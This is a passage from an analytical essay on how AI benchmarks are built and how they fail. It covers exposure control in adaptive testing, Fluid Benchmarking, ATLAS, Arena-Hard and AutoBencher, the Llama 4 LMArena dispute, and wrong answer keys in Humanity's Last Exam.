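ETS had options for limiting exposure from the start. Its own research report *Controlling Item Exposure Rates in a Realistic Adaptive Testing Paradigm* (1993) discusses two of them. One is to pick at random among the most informative items. The other is a cap that Sympson and Hetter proposed in 1985, which Georgiadou, Triantafillou and Economides (2007), in *A Review of Item Exposure Control Strategies for Computerized Adaptive Testing*, explain in detail. A tester can apply it as follows:

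1. Choose the highest acceptable exposure, say 20%. It must be above the test length divided by the size of the bank, because a 30-item test from a bank of 250 has an average exposure of 12% under any method.
2. Simulate the test with a realistic range of abilities, and record how often the rule selects each item.
3. Give each item a probability of use. If the rule selects an item for 80% of test-takers, its probability is 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25. Items that it selects for 20% or fewer get a probability of 1.
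4. Run the simulation again with these probabilities, because blocking popular items makes the rule select others more often. Adjust and repeat until no item exceeds the cap by more than a small margin.
5. In the live test, draw a random number between 0 and 1 whenever the rule selects an item. Give the item if the number is no higher than its probability. Otherwise set it aside for that test-taker and consider the next most informative item.

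The loss of precision depends on how good the replacement items are. A 30-item test whose items all matched the test-taker's ability and had a discrimination of 2 would have a standard error of 1/√30, or about 0.18. If the cap meant using items with a discrimination of 1.5 instead, the standard error would rise to 0.24, and the test would need about 53 items to restore the original precision. The tester also has to repeat the simulations whenever the bank or the mix of test-takers changes.

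An overall cap can miss heavy exposure within one group. If 10% of test-takers are very strong, an item that only they see, and that all of them see, has an exposure of just 10%. A version by Stocking and Lewis sets separate probabilities for each level of ability. In one comparison that Georgiadou and colleagues review, it controlled exposure best of five methods but lost some precision, particularly for the strongest and weakest test-takers.

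Chang and Ying took a different approach in 1999, saving highly discriminating items for late in the test. Early on, the ability estimate may be far off, and a highly discriminating item gives little information about a test-taker whose ability is far from the item's difficulty. Using such items too soon can even prevent the estimate from recovering. *Nonlinear Sequential Designs for Logistic Item Response Theory Models* (Chang and Ying, 2009) gives an extreme case in which discrimination grows without limit. After an unlucky run of wrong answers, each new answer moves the estimate so little that it never gets back to the true ability.

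In *Maximum information stratification method for controlling item exposure in computerized adaptive testing*, Barrada, Mazuela and Olea sort a bank of 250 items by discrimination into five layers of 50. A 30-item test takes six items from each layer, starting with the least discriminating layer. Within a layer, the software chooses the item whose difficulty is closest to the current estimate of the test-taker's ability.

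This works less well if difficult items also tend to be steep, because the layers then differ in difficulty. The remedy is to sort the bank by difficulty first, divide it into 50 groups of five, and put the flattest item in each group in the first layer, the next flattest in the second, and so on. In simulations with a correlation of 0.5 between difficulty and discrimination, this reduced the typical error in ability estimates from 0.302 to 0.291 and removed about three quarters of the unevenness in exposure.

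Layering is usually somewhat less precise than always choosing the most informative item, because every test has to include flat items. Gu, Ling and Qu (2019), in *A Modified a-Stratified Method for Computerized Adaptive Testing*, note that it may also use too few steep items at the end of the test. A refined version takes more items from the upper layers. Layering also does not guarantee a limit on how often an item is used, so a tester with a small bank needs to add one.

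### Fluid Benchmarking and ATLAS

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, applied adaptive testing to models during training, when developers test the same model repeatedly. They fitted a separate two-parameter model to each of six benchmarks, using results from 102 language models. They then tested six other models at 61 to 94 stages of training each, choosing the most informative item at every step of the test.

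The researchers checked the rankings by measuring how much each model's rank on one benchmark differed from its rank on another that tests the same kind of ability. They also measured how much scores fluctuated during training, dividing the total movement between stages by the overall change. Lower values are better on both measures. To separate the effects of item selection and scoring, they tested random items with ordinary scoring and random items with IRT ability estimates.

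| Measure | Items | Random items, ordinary score | Random items, IRT ability | Fluid Benchmarking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average difference in rank | 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| | 100 | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 |
| | 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |
| Movement between stages | 10 | 29.0 | 18.2 | 10.7 |
| | 100 | 19.8 | 17.8 | 6.1 |
| | 500 | 10.2 | 10.9 | 4.9 |

With 100 items, most of the improvement in rankings comes from IRT scoring, which also works with random items. Adaptive selection mainly makes the scores steadier. On MMLU, Fluid Benchmarking gave better rankings and steadier scores than random sampling did with fifty times as many items. It also largely avoided questions with wrong answer keys, because they tend to have low discrimination. Its 100-item tests contained an average of 0.01 mislabeled MMLU questions, compared with 0.75 under random selection.

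The method works less well for a model stronger than all 102 used for fitting. Items that none of them passed get nearly the same estimated difficulty, so the software cannot pick the ones that best suit the new model. Hofmann and colleagues recommend regular refitting. The selection rule also has no exposure control, so every model starts with the same item, and two models with the same pattern of right and wrong answers get the same test.

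*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) presents ATLAS, a method designed for finished models that includes some exposure control. After the opening item, ATLAS picks each later item at random from the five most informative. It stops when the standard error falls below a chosen threshold, with a minimum of 30 items and a maximum of 500. The item estimates come from more than 3,000 models on each of five benchmarks, and the team tested the method on several hundred other models.

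At the strictest stopping threshold, a standard error of 0.1, ATLAS used an average of 41 of HellaSwag's 5,600 usable items. Its ability estimates differed from those based on all the items by 0.157 on average, compared with 0.240 for 100 random items. If the standard errors were accurate, the average difference should have been about 0.08, so ATLAS's estimates on HellaSwag seem to be less precise than their standard errors indicate.

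The advantage is smaller when predicting the ordinary score. On HellaSwag, ATLAS predicted the full score with an average error of 2.0 percentage points, against 2.4 for 100 random items. On GSM8K, it used 70 items and had an average error of 3.9 points, worse than the 2.6 for 100 random items. Between 23% and 31% of models moved more than ten places when the team ranked them by ability instead of accuracy. That comparison used all the items, so it shows the effect of IRT scoring rather than how accurately the short tests rank models.

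Two models' ATLAS tests shared between 11% and 24% of their items on average, and the reported average exposure was below 12% on every benchmark. But the HellaSwag tests reused items much more than random selection would, since two random sets of 41 items would share less than 1% on average. Average exposure over the whole HellaSwag bank should also be 41/5,600, or 0.7%, but the reported figure is 3.9%, probably because the average leaves out items that no model received. If so, the tests used only about 1,060 of the 5,600 items.

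An average also hides the most exposed items. ATLAS always starts with the item whose difficulty is closest to zero, so that item's exposure is 100%. The second item is one of at most ten, five for a right answer to the first and five for a wrong one. Small item banks allow even less variety. At the strictest threshold, every model had to answer all 77 usable items from MMLU's college chemistry questions.

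### Students and language models

Li and colleagues say low exposure reduces the risk of memorization, but it offers little protection on the benchmarks they used, because the questions are public. Both teams have also released their item estimates, so a developer could work out which items its model is likely to be given. Exposure control only makes sense for a private item bank.

When the item bank is private, adaptive tests for language models share some problems with those for students. The selection rule favors a few steep items whoever takes the test, and test-takers of similar ability tend to see the same ones. Those who know an item in advance find it easier, so their ability estimates come out too high.

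Copying is much easier for an AI developer, though. Kaplan needed about 20 people to reconstruct most of an item bank from memory, whereas a developer can log the exact text of every item a tester sends to its online model. The developer can also submit many versions of its model, or have one deliberately answer wrongly, to draw out items at every level of difficulty. It may promise not to keep the items, but the tester can't easily check.

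A leak also spreads further among language models than among students. Each student has to find and learn the leaked answers, whereas a developer can train a model on them once and every copy will have learned them. Later models will learn them too if the items stay in the training data, and if someone posts the items online, they can end up in other companies' training data.

The usual exposure rate is therefore a poor guide to risk. If a tester shows an item to only 5% of models, but these include one from each major developer, all of those developers may have it. Counting the developers that have received each item is more useful. Testers can avoid the problem by running models on hardware they control, which is easy when the weights are public. They can use such models to estimate the properties of a private item bank without showing any items to the models' developers.

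Leaks are also harder to notice with language models. ETS could see that average scores had jumped in a few places and stayed flat elsewhere, but new language models often score much higher than old ones for legitimate reasons. A better check is to compare a model's results on heavily used items with its results on new items of similar difficulty. The tester can estimate the difficulty of the new items by running public models on them locally.

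If a model is available only through its developer's service, the safest policy is to retire each item for that developer after one test, much as ETS retired its paper forms. At 41 items per test, ten releases from one company would use up 410 items, including many of the steepest in the bank. Later tests would then need more items to reach the same precision.

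## Arena-Hard: producing discriminating prompts automatically

A tester who retires items after one use needs a steady supply of new ones. One possible source is Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena, then Arena), a website that researchers at UC Berkeley started in 2023. Every day, visitors type prompts, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into chess-style ratings, and AI companies watch the resulting ranking closely.

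Ranking a new model this way takes thousands of votes. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) introduces Arena-Hard, a fixed test that needs no voters. Its 500 prompts come from those the visitors wrote, and running one model on it costs about $20.

### From 200,000 prompts to 500

The selection had five steps:

1. The team took 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena and removed duplicates, longer conversations and anything not in English.
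2. A clustering program sorted the rest into about 4,000 topics.
3. GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model, gave each prompt one point for each of seven qualities: specificity, domain knowledge, complexity, problem-solving, creativity, technical accuracy and real-world application.
4. The team dropped prompts with fewer than six points and topics with an average below five. Game development and mathematical proofs scored well, while "Flirty Texting Strategies" did not.
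5. From the 500 or so remaining topics, they picked 250 at random and took two prompts from each.

GPT-4-Turbo scored the prompts by reading them, without a panel of models answering them first. The method therefore assumes that prompts with these qualities will separate models. The team checked this on three pairs of models, and in each pair the stronger model won more often as the prompts' quality score rose. Having GPT-4-Turbo read all 200,000 prompts cost about $500. Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, could do the job for $45 and produced a similarly good test.

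Arena-Hard has no answer key, so GPT-4-Turbo judges each answer against one from an older model, GPT-4-0314. It does this twice per prompt, swapping the order of the answers, which gives 1,000 judgments for each model tested.

### Separability and agreement

Li, Chiang and colleagues define separability as the share of model pairs whose 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. For example, a test separates two models with intervals of 57–63% and 50–56%, but not two with intervals of 57–63% and 54–60%. Arena-Hard separated 87.4% of the 190 pairs among twenty well-known models, while MT-Bench, an earlier test with an automatic judge, separated 22.6%.

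That comparison is weak evidence about the selection of prompts, because MT-Bench has only 160 prompts and scores answers differently. A better comparison uses WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. Li, Chiang and colleagues selected 250 WildChat prompts with their method, drew another 250 at random, and scored both sets the same way.

| 250 prompts from WildChat | Separability | Agreement with human votes |
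|---|---|---|
| Selected | 86.7% | 88.6% |
| Random | 75.6% | 36.4% |

Random prompts already separated three quarters of the model pairs, but often ranked the models in a different order from human voters. Selecting prompts therefore mostly brought the order closer to the voters' order. A test with high separability can still be bad if it separates models by the wrong quality.

A pair of models scores 1 for agreement if the test and the human votes both separate the models and put them in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite, and 0 if either fails to separate them. The average for Arena-Hard was 90.9%. This is higher than the definition allows, because Arena-Hard left 12.6% of pairs unseparated and each of those should count as zero. The average probably covers only the pairs that the human votes separate. Adjusting both rankings for the style of the answers, such as their length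 and formatting, raised agreement to 98.6%.

These figures are based on early-2024 models and on prompts that lean towards technical subjects. The judge also ranked OpenAI's models slightly higher, and Anthropic's lower, than human voters did.

### Models that write the questions

Other systems write new items. *IDGen* (Lin, Xie and colleagues, 2024) started from questions written by people and used Tencent's Hunyuan model to make them harder, for example by restricting the vocabulary of the answer or adding a variable to a mathematics problem. Hunyuan also wrote new questions about its own answers to existing ones. Two models then checked each mathematics problem for contradictions, such as a box that would have to contain 7.5 yellow balls.

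IDGen measures success with an index similar to the discrimination index D. For each question, it subtracts the average score of the bottom half of the models from that of the top half, then divides by the maximum score. D forms the two groups by total test score, whereas IDGen ranks the models by their scores on the question itself. Item C from the opening example would therefore get a perfect 1, just like item A, even though mostly weak systems pass it. IDGen's index measures how widely the scores on a question are spread, regardless of which models score higher.

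When 104 experts scored the answers of five models, IDGen's questions reached an average index of 0.204, compared with 0.140 for WizardLM, the best of the comparison sets. The models averaged 51.92 out of 100 on IDGen's questions, with a variance of 10.06 between models, compared with 69.12 and 3.08 on WizardLM. Much of the gain seems to come from the especially hard questions the team gave IDGen to rewrite. When IDGen started from the same 175 ordinary questions as Self-Instruct, an older method, it reached 0.137, compared with 0.109 for Self-Instruct.

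*AutoBencher* (Li, Kaiyom and colleagues, 2024) uses GPT-4 to search for whole topics on which models do badly. In each of eight rounds, GPT-4 proposes five topics within a field such as history and writes 50 questions on each. A second model answers them, and GPT-4 is given that model's accuracy on each topic before proposing the next five. GPT-4 can consult Wikipedia or run Python code while writing, so it can write questions that it could not answer unaided. The tested models cannot use either tool.

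The program then picks the topic with the highest value of

novelty + difficulty + 10 × separability

Difficulty is the error rate of the best model. Separability here means the average distance between the models' accuracies and their mean, so accuracies of 50%, 60% and 70% give a separability of 6.7 points. Novelty is 1 minus the rank correlation between the models' actual accuracies and those the program predicts from their results on earlier tests.

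AutoBencher's questions were 22% more difficult than those in existing tests such as MMLU, and they lowered the rank correlation by 27%. On history questions, the best model's error rate rose from 10.3% to 44.0%. Separability rose by only about one percentage point on average, and in mathematics it fell from 0.178 to 0.122.

A low item-rest correlation is normally a sign that an item is flawed, but AutoBencher's novelty criterion favors topics on which models rank in an unusual order. On Fordism, the system of mass production named after Henry Ford, Google's Gemini Pro fell from an average rank of 6 in economics to 16, and the much smaller OpenChat-3.5 rose from 8 to 2. This may reveal a real gap in Gemini's knowledge, but wrong answer keys and chance can also reorder models. Across sets of 50 questions, the score of a model with a true accuracy of 60% has a standard deviation of about seven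 percentage points. Human checkers found errors in about 5% of AutoBencher's questions, and in 7.2% of those on science.

### Reading an item or trying it out

Arena-Hard's selector judges prompts by reading them. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) suggests that models are poor at judging human exam questions this way. The researchers gave 42 models 793 reading questions from Cambridge English exams, along with the correct answers, and asked them to estimate how well each question discriminates between stronger and weaker students, which real students' answers had already shown.

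The estimates were nearly useless. Among questions for students at the same level, the median rank correlation with the true values was 0.012, and the best of 168 combinations of model and prompt reached 0.172. Showing GPT-5.5 four worked examples taught it the usual range of values but lowered its within-level correlation from 0.103 to 0.038.

Chen and colleagues then had the models answer the questions, treated each model as a test-taker, and calculated item-rest correlations from the results. The correlation between these values and the students' was 0.231, which is better but still too weak for choosing exam questions. The useful variation came mainly from differences between models. Telling a model to act as a weak student did not reliably produce a weak student's mistakes.

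Models may be better at predicting what separates other models. Lin and colleagues trained a model on real models' scores to sort questions into four levels of discrimination, and reported 0.72 agreement with human evaluations. But testing an item on models gives direct evidence and costs very little for short questions.

### What a discriminating item costs

Suppose a designer has 10,000 candidate questions and runs ten models on each question four times. The repeats help distinguish a model that usually passes from one that was lucky once. This takes 10,000 × 10 × 4 = 400,000 calls. If each call uses 250 tokens (pieces of words) for the question and 750 for the answer, the total is 400 million tokens. At $10 per million, a reasonable average for a mix of expensive and cheap models, the screening costs $4,000, or 40 cents per candidate.

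Candidate questions can cost even less. One run of AutoBencher produces up to 2,000 questions for about $15, so 10,000 would cost about $75. Expert work costs far more. Li, Chiang and colleagues put the cost of GPQA, the graduate-level science test, at over $120,000 for about 500 questions, or about $240 each. The budget below assumes that the designer keeps 500 items and pays two experts $100 an hour each, with each expert spending half an hour on every item.

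| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| A model drafts 10,000 candidates | $75 |
| Ten models try each candidate four times | $4,000 |
| Experts check the 500 items kept | $50,000 |
| For comparison: experts produce 500 items at GPQA's rate | $120,000 |
| For comparison: experts produce all 10,000 candidates at that rate | $2,400,000 |

Finding items on which models differ therefore costs less than making sure those items are correct. The designer can save money by checking only the items that pass screening, but these are the items that most need checking. If 5% of 10,000 candidates have wrong answer keys, there are 500 bad items and 9,500 good ones. A filter that selects items models fail, and keeps 4% of the good items and 40% of the bad ones, would leave 380 good and 200 bad, so more than a third of the test would be wrong. Choosing items by discrimination would remove more of the bad ones, though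 not all.

Screening also becomes expensive when answers are long. A reasoning model may write 10,000 tokens before it answers, which would raise the cost to about $44,000. For coding tasks that cost $5 per attempt, the total would be $2 million.

Arena-Hard has no answer keys, which saves the work of checking them but makes its results depend on an automatic judge. A developer can raise a model's score by exploiting the judge's preferences without improving the model's answers.

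### Llama 4 and the private variants

LMArena, the source of Arena-Hard's prompts, became the subject of a dispute in April 2025, when Meta released its Llama 4 models. An experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick ranked second on LMArena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Users soon noticed that the public version behaved differently. In more than 2,000 comparisons that LMArena published, the experimental version gave longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

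LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that its Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that LMArena's rules had not specifically forbidden such versions, and that Meta had labelled the model as experimental. LMArena then tested the public version, which ranked below older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Wiggers's *Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranks below older rival AI models*. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later said of the Llama 4 benchmarks that the "results were fudged a little bit". The team had used different models for different tests, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

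Meta had also tested many versions before the launch. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) identified 27 private Meta variants on the main Arena in one month, and another 16 on the Arena's leaderboard for models that read images. Google had ten private models on the main Arena between January and March. The companies did not have to publish the scores of variants they abandoned. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the Arena.

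Picking the best-scoring of many variants raises the reported score partly by luck. To show this, Singh and colleagues submitted the same Cohere model twice under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is noise. That is true, but a developer who publishes only the higher score still benefits from it.

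The size of the benefit depends on how many votes each variant gets. The two copies' scores had standard errors of about 10 points, which would make the best of 27 identical variants score about 20 points too high on average. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points from 50 variants with 3,000 votes, and says this gain shrinks towards zero as new votes come in. Singh and colleagues also ran a simulation, but it deserves little weight. They report a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another, and LMArena points out that they chose the spread between variants arbitrarily.

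Real differences between variants can affect scores more than luck does. Two versions of a larger Cohere model, both candidates for release, scored 1059 and 1097. LMArena defends choosing between such versions, arguing that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. That defence is fair if the developer releases the version that won and if Arena voters want what other users want. The first condition was not met with Llama 4, and the second is doubtful because the site's visitors lean towards software developers.

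The two sides also disagree about access to private testing. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic laboratories and concluded that only some companies knew about the option. LMArena replies that it published its policy in March 2024, that any developer could submit variants, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere itself since January 2025.

### Training on Arena conversations

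Private testing also gives a developer data, because its model receives a visitor's prompt in every battle. Cohere collected about three times as many prompts with three variants on the site as with one. These prompts partly predict later ones, since 7.3% of those Cohere received in December 2024 came up again word for word in January.

To test how much such data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model that differed only in the share of training data from the Arena. They measured how often each copy beat Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, with GPT-4o as judge.

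| Share of training data from the Arena | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112%, while the MMLU score fell slightly. Singh and colleagues take this as a sign of overfitting, in which the model adapted to the Arena without improving in general. LMArena replies that the experiment used Arena-Hard, which has 500 fixed prompts and an automatic judge, and so did not measure gains with human voters. That limits the claim about the live ranking, but the result is still evidence against Arena-Hard.

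MMLU is a weak control here because it tests knowledge with multiple-choice questions, and practice on real users' requests could make a model better at answering them without teaching it more facts. Testing on prompts from another source, such as WildChat, would show whether the improvement carries over. Until someone does that, it is unclear how much of the gain comes from gaming.

The experiment shows that replacing the prompts, though cheap, has limits. For another $500, a designer could select 500 new prompts from recent conversations, and a model that had memorized the old ones would lose that advantage. But a model trained on Arena conversations in general would probably keep much of its lead, because the new prompts would come from the same users and resemble the ones in its training data.

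### The new rules

Singh and colleagues recommended that LMArena publish the score of every variant, with no option to withdraw it, and cap the number of private variants, for example at three per company at a time. LMArena chose milder changes. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, in September 2025 it introduced a "preliminary" label for models that were tested anonymously before release, which they carry until they have collected enough new votes.

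The April 2026 version of Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, also addresses the Llama 4 problem. A developer that wants a score listed before a model is generally available must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. If they turn out to differ, Arena removes the model until it can test it again. Developers may still test multiple variants, with no fixed limit, and withdraw them. They receive the results privately, and Arena shares conversation data from these tests to help them improve their models.

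New votes should gradually remove the part of a score that comes from luck. If Arena pools new votes with old ones, a lucky 11-point advantage from 3,000 early votes would fall to about 5.5 points after another 3,000. New votes cannot remove an advantage that comes from tuning a model to Arena's voters, because the new voters will tend to like the same things.

Arena also has a commercial interest in good relations with the companies it ranks. Since September 2025 it has sold them detailed evaluations based on its users' feedback, and in October 2026 investors valued it at $3.1 billion, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). Arena returned to automatic judging in July 2026, when it launched AutoEvals, which ranks models using reward models trained on millions of its users' votes, according to its *Product Changelog*.

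## Humanity's Last Exam: paying experts for questions that models fail

Arena-Hard picked its prompts by having a model read them. For Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), experts wrote questions, a panel of models tried to answer them, and only the questions the panel failed moved forward. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing models, released the exam in January 2025. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), published in *Nature*, describes it. One question asks how many paired tendons a certain small bone supports in hummingbirds. Another asks for a translation of a Palmyrene inscription from a Roman tombstone. Mathematics makes up 41% of the exam.

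### From 70,000 attempts to 2,500 questions

Humanity's Last Exam offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Contributors of accepted questions could also become co-authors of the paper. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed. The prizes come to $200 per public question, a little less than GPQA's $240 or so, though this leaves out the cost of reviewing.

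Each contributor supplied a question, an answer and a written solution. The screening models were GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, plus o1-mini and o1-preview for questions without an image. A question that required an exact answer passed only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question, which had at least five options, passed if no more than one model got it right, because that model might have guessed. If six models guessed at random among five options, a question would pass 66% of the time under this rule, but only 26% of the time if every model had to get it wrong.

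| Stage | Questions |
|---|---|
| Attempts against the screening panel | more than 70,000 |
| Questions that defeated the panel and went to reviewers | about 13,000 |
| Candidates left after expert review | about 6,000 |
| First public release | 3,000 |
| Final public set | 2,500 |

The figure for the first release comes from Scale AI. After readers reported errors, the makers cut the exam to 2,500 questions, also removing those that a web search could easily answer. They kept a private held-out set and formed a second one from questions that arrived after the launch.

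Reviewers with graduate degrees gave each question one to three reviews, and contributors revised their questions in response. Organizers and expert reviewers then approved the best ones. Reviewers did not have to verify the full solution to a question.

Contributors could also revise a question that had not defeated the panel. When a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, the organizers encouraged them to change details such as the number of answer options. Repeated tries make it more likely that a question gets through by luck. If each version independently has a 20% chance of defeating the whole panel, someone who enters five has a 67% chance of getting at least one through.

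### What the first scores measured

The four main panel models scored 2.7% (GPT-4o), 4.1% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet), 4.6% (Gemini 1.5 Pro) and 8.0% (o1) on the finished exam. About three quarters of the questions required exact answers, and the panel had already failed all of those once, so repeating the same answers would have earned the models zero on that portion. They scored higher mainly because a model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next.

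This makes the scores a poor guide to which panel model is better. Suppose there are 100 candidate questions. Model X always answers 30 correctly and fails the other 70. Model Y has a 50% chance of answering each of 20 others correctly and always fails the rest. X is stronger, with 30% against about 10%. The filter removes X's 30 questions and about ten that Y happened to get right, which leaves 60. On a second run, X scores zero and Y gets about five right, or 8%.

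The gap between o1 and GPT-4o is too large to be explained by chance in which questions were chosen, and o1 was surely the stronger model. But the multiple-choice rule may have helped o1, because it let one panel model answer a question correctly, and that model would most often be the strongest. DeepSeek-R1, which was not on the panel, scored 8.5% on the text-only questions. Its near-tie with o1 doesn't show that the two were equally good, because the filter removed questions that o1 could answer but did not test R1. R1's score does show that the exam was hard for a model not used in the filtering. "Humanity's Last Exam" warns that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

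The filter also affected the exam's other main finding, that models were badly overconfident. The makers asked each model for its confidence in its answers and compared this with its accuracy. Suppose a model is 80% confident in each of its answers to 100 questions and gets 80 right, so it is perfectly calibrated. A failure filter removes those 80 questions and keeps the 20 it got wrong, so the model looks very overconfident, with 80% confidence and no correct answers. The filter can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini 2.5 Pro, a later model that was not on the panel, had a calibration error of 72%, against 88% for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

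### The climb past 60%

In the preprint of *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) thought it plausible that models would score above 50% by the end of 2025. That was slightly too early, at least for models without tools. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro, one of the strongest models of late 2025, and it scored 40.4% on the text-only questions.

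Scores from 2026 are harder to compare because some models could search the web or use other tools. A news article by Voss (2026), *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops AI Index as MMLU Loses Relevance*, lists scores with and without tools separately. The leaderboard in LLM Stats' *Humanity's Last Exam* doesn't show which scores involved tools, but its figure for GPT-5.5 Pro matches Voss's figure with tools, so it probably mixes the two. The most recent scores are in *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark* by Artificial Analysis, an independent tester.

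| Model | Score | Tools | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | none mentioned | *Nature* paper |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | none mentioned | *Nature* paper |
| Gemini 3 Pro, text-only questions | 40.4% | none mentioned | Zhai and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.7, April 2026 | 46.9% | no | Voss |
| GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026 | 57.2% | yes | Voss |
| Claude Mythos Preview, May 2026 | 64.7% | unclear | LLM Stats |
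| Claude Fable 5.1, October 2026 | 59.1% | none mentioned | Artificial Analysis |
| Claude Opus 5.5, October 2026 | 61.4% | none mentioned | Artificial Analysis |

Artificial Analysis mentions tools in its descriptions of several other tests but not this one, so the October models probably worked without search. If so, the best score without tools rose by about 14 points in six months. The two April scores come from different models, so the ten-point gap between them does not measure what tools add.

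### How a failure filter collects wrong answer keys

A question with a wrong answer key passes a failure filter almost every time, because a model that answers it correctly is marked wrong. Suppose, again purely for illustration, that 5% of 10,000 candidates have wrong keys, as in the Arena-Hard cost example, and that the filter passes 99% of those but only 15% of the sound questions. It then keeps 495 questions with wrong keys and 1,425 sound ones, which raises the share of wrong keys from 5% to about 26%.

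HLE's actual pass rate, about 13,000 of 70,000 attempts (18.6%), gives a rough idea of this effect's size. If 99% of questions with wrong answer keys passed, the filter would multiply their share by 0.99/0.186, or about 5.3. An error rate of 1% among the attempts would become 5%, and 3% would become 16%. The true factor for distinct questions may be smaller, since the 70,000 attempts probably include several versions of some questions.

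Better screening models make the problem worse. In the example, if the panel failed only 5% of the sound questions, 475 of them would remain alongside the same 495 questions with wrong keys, which would then make up more than half of the exam.

An expert who has made an error is badly placed to notice it, because the models' answers would also differ from the expert's if the question were sound and the models had failed it. One easy precaution would be to send a question for extra review when the failing models all give the same answer. Their agreement would only be a warning sign, because strong models sometimes choose the same wrong option, as Land and Bikel saw in GPQA Diamond.

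### The disputed error rate

In 2025, FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI tools for science, audited the exam's chemistry and biology questions using human reviewers and an AI system that searched the literature. It concluded that about 29% of the answers were wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse blamed the exam's original review process, in which experts spent only a few minutes on each question, and released a smaller set of questions that it had vetted.

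The makers reply in the *Nature* paper with lower figures. They hired students from leading American universities to solve two samples of 200 questions in full. The organizers, students and question writers then discussed each suspected error until they agreed. The makers used the first sample to find and fix common faults, then estimated the rate of expert disagreement in the public set at 15.4%, with a margin of error of about five points either way. They add that other well-known benchmarks have similar rates.

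On a biology, chemistry and health subset, they found 18% disagreement. Counting every question that even one reviewer disputed would have raised the figure to 25%, close to FutureHouse's. They argue that a single reviewer often misses something, such as a decades-old paper that supports the answer. Some questions also draw on contributors' own experiments, which outsiders cannot look up. Others require picking the most plausible of the listed options, and reviewers had wrongly looked for proof that the option was correct in general.

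These are fair points, and the fall from 25% to 18% suggests that discussion saves some good questions. But the process mainly re-examines questions that someone has challenged. If the first reviewer misses a wrong answer key, it doesn't get that second check, and the question's author has a reason to defend it. The makers' figures could therefore be too low for the same reason that FutureHouse's may be too high.

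Zhai and colleagues at Alibaba reviewed all 2,500 questions. They accepted 668 unchanged, revised 1,143, and left 689 as uncertain. The revised and uncertain questions make up nearly three quarters of the exam, but not all of them are wrong. Many revisions changed only the written solution, which doesn't affect scores, and in physics, engineering and the humanities most of the uncertain questions were hard to verify rather than clearly mistaken.

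Their test results give a better idea of how many questions had faults that could affect scores. Gemini 3 Pro's score rose from 19.0% to 48.9% on the text-only questions whose wording or key they had changed, and by 7.8 points on all the text-only questions. Since the other questions stayed the same, the changed ones must make up about 7.8/29.9, or 26%, of the total. The results for the other six models imply between 24% and 29%. Some of these changes only fixed notation, so the share of wrong keys is lower.

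| Audit | Questions | Share disputed or changed |
|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | chemistry and biology | about 29% |
| Makers, one dissent enough | biology, chemistry and health | 25% |
| Makers, several reviewers | biology, chemistry and health | 18% |
| Makers | sample of the public set | 15.4% |
| Zhai and colleagues, wording or key changed | all text-only questions | about 26% (implied) |

One of the corrected questions shows why the auditors disagree. In speculative decoding, one language model drafts text and a second accepts or rejects each piece. The question is how often the second model accepts the draft when both are the same model. The corrected answer is always, which is right in theory. The original answer was slightly less often, because the hardware computes the two steps differently and the results differ a little. Someone who has built such a system might well defend the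 original answer, and the makers wanted to test this sort of practical knowledge.

Another reason to be careful with the revised keys is that Zhai and colleagues used models' answers as evidence. People made the final decisions, but they had answers from several leading models, each of which attempted every question eight times. This could have pulled some keys towards what models tend to say, which would raise the models' scores. Alibaba also develops the Qwen models, which were among those tested.

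Correcting the questions raised all seven models' scores on the full text-only set by between 8 and 12 points but left their order unchanged, except that two models that had tied no longer did. The errors had more effect on how far models seemed from mastering the exam. If 15% of the answer keys are wrong, a system that answered everything correctly would score only about 85%. Voss's figure of around 90% for human experts is therefore hard to believe, and no single person is an expert in all the exam's subjects anyway.

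### Looking for signs of gaming

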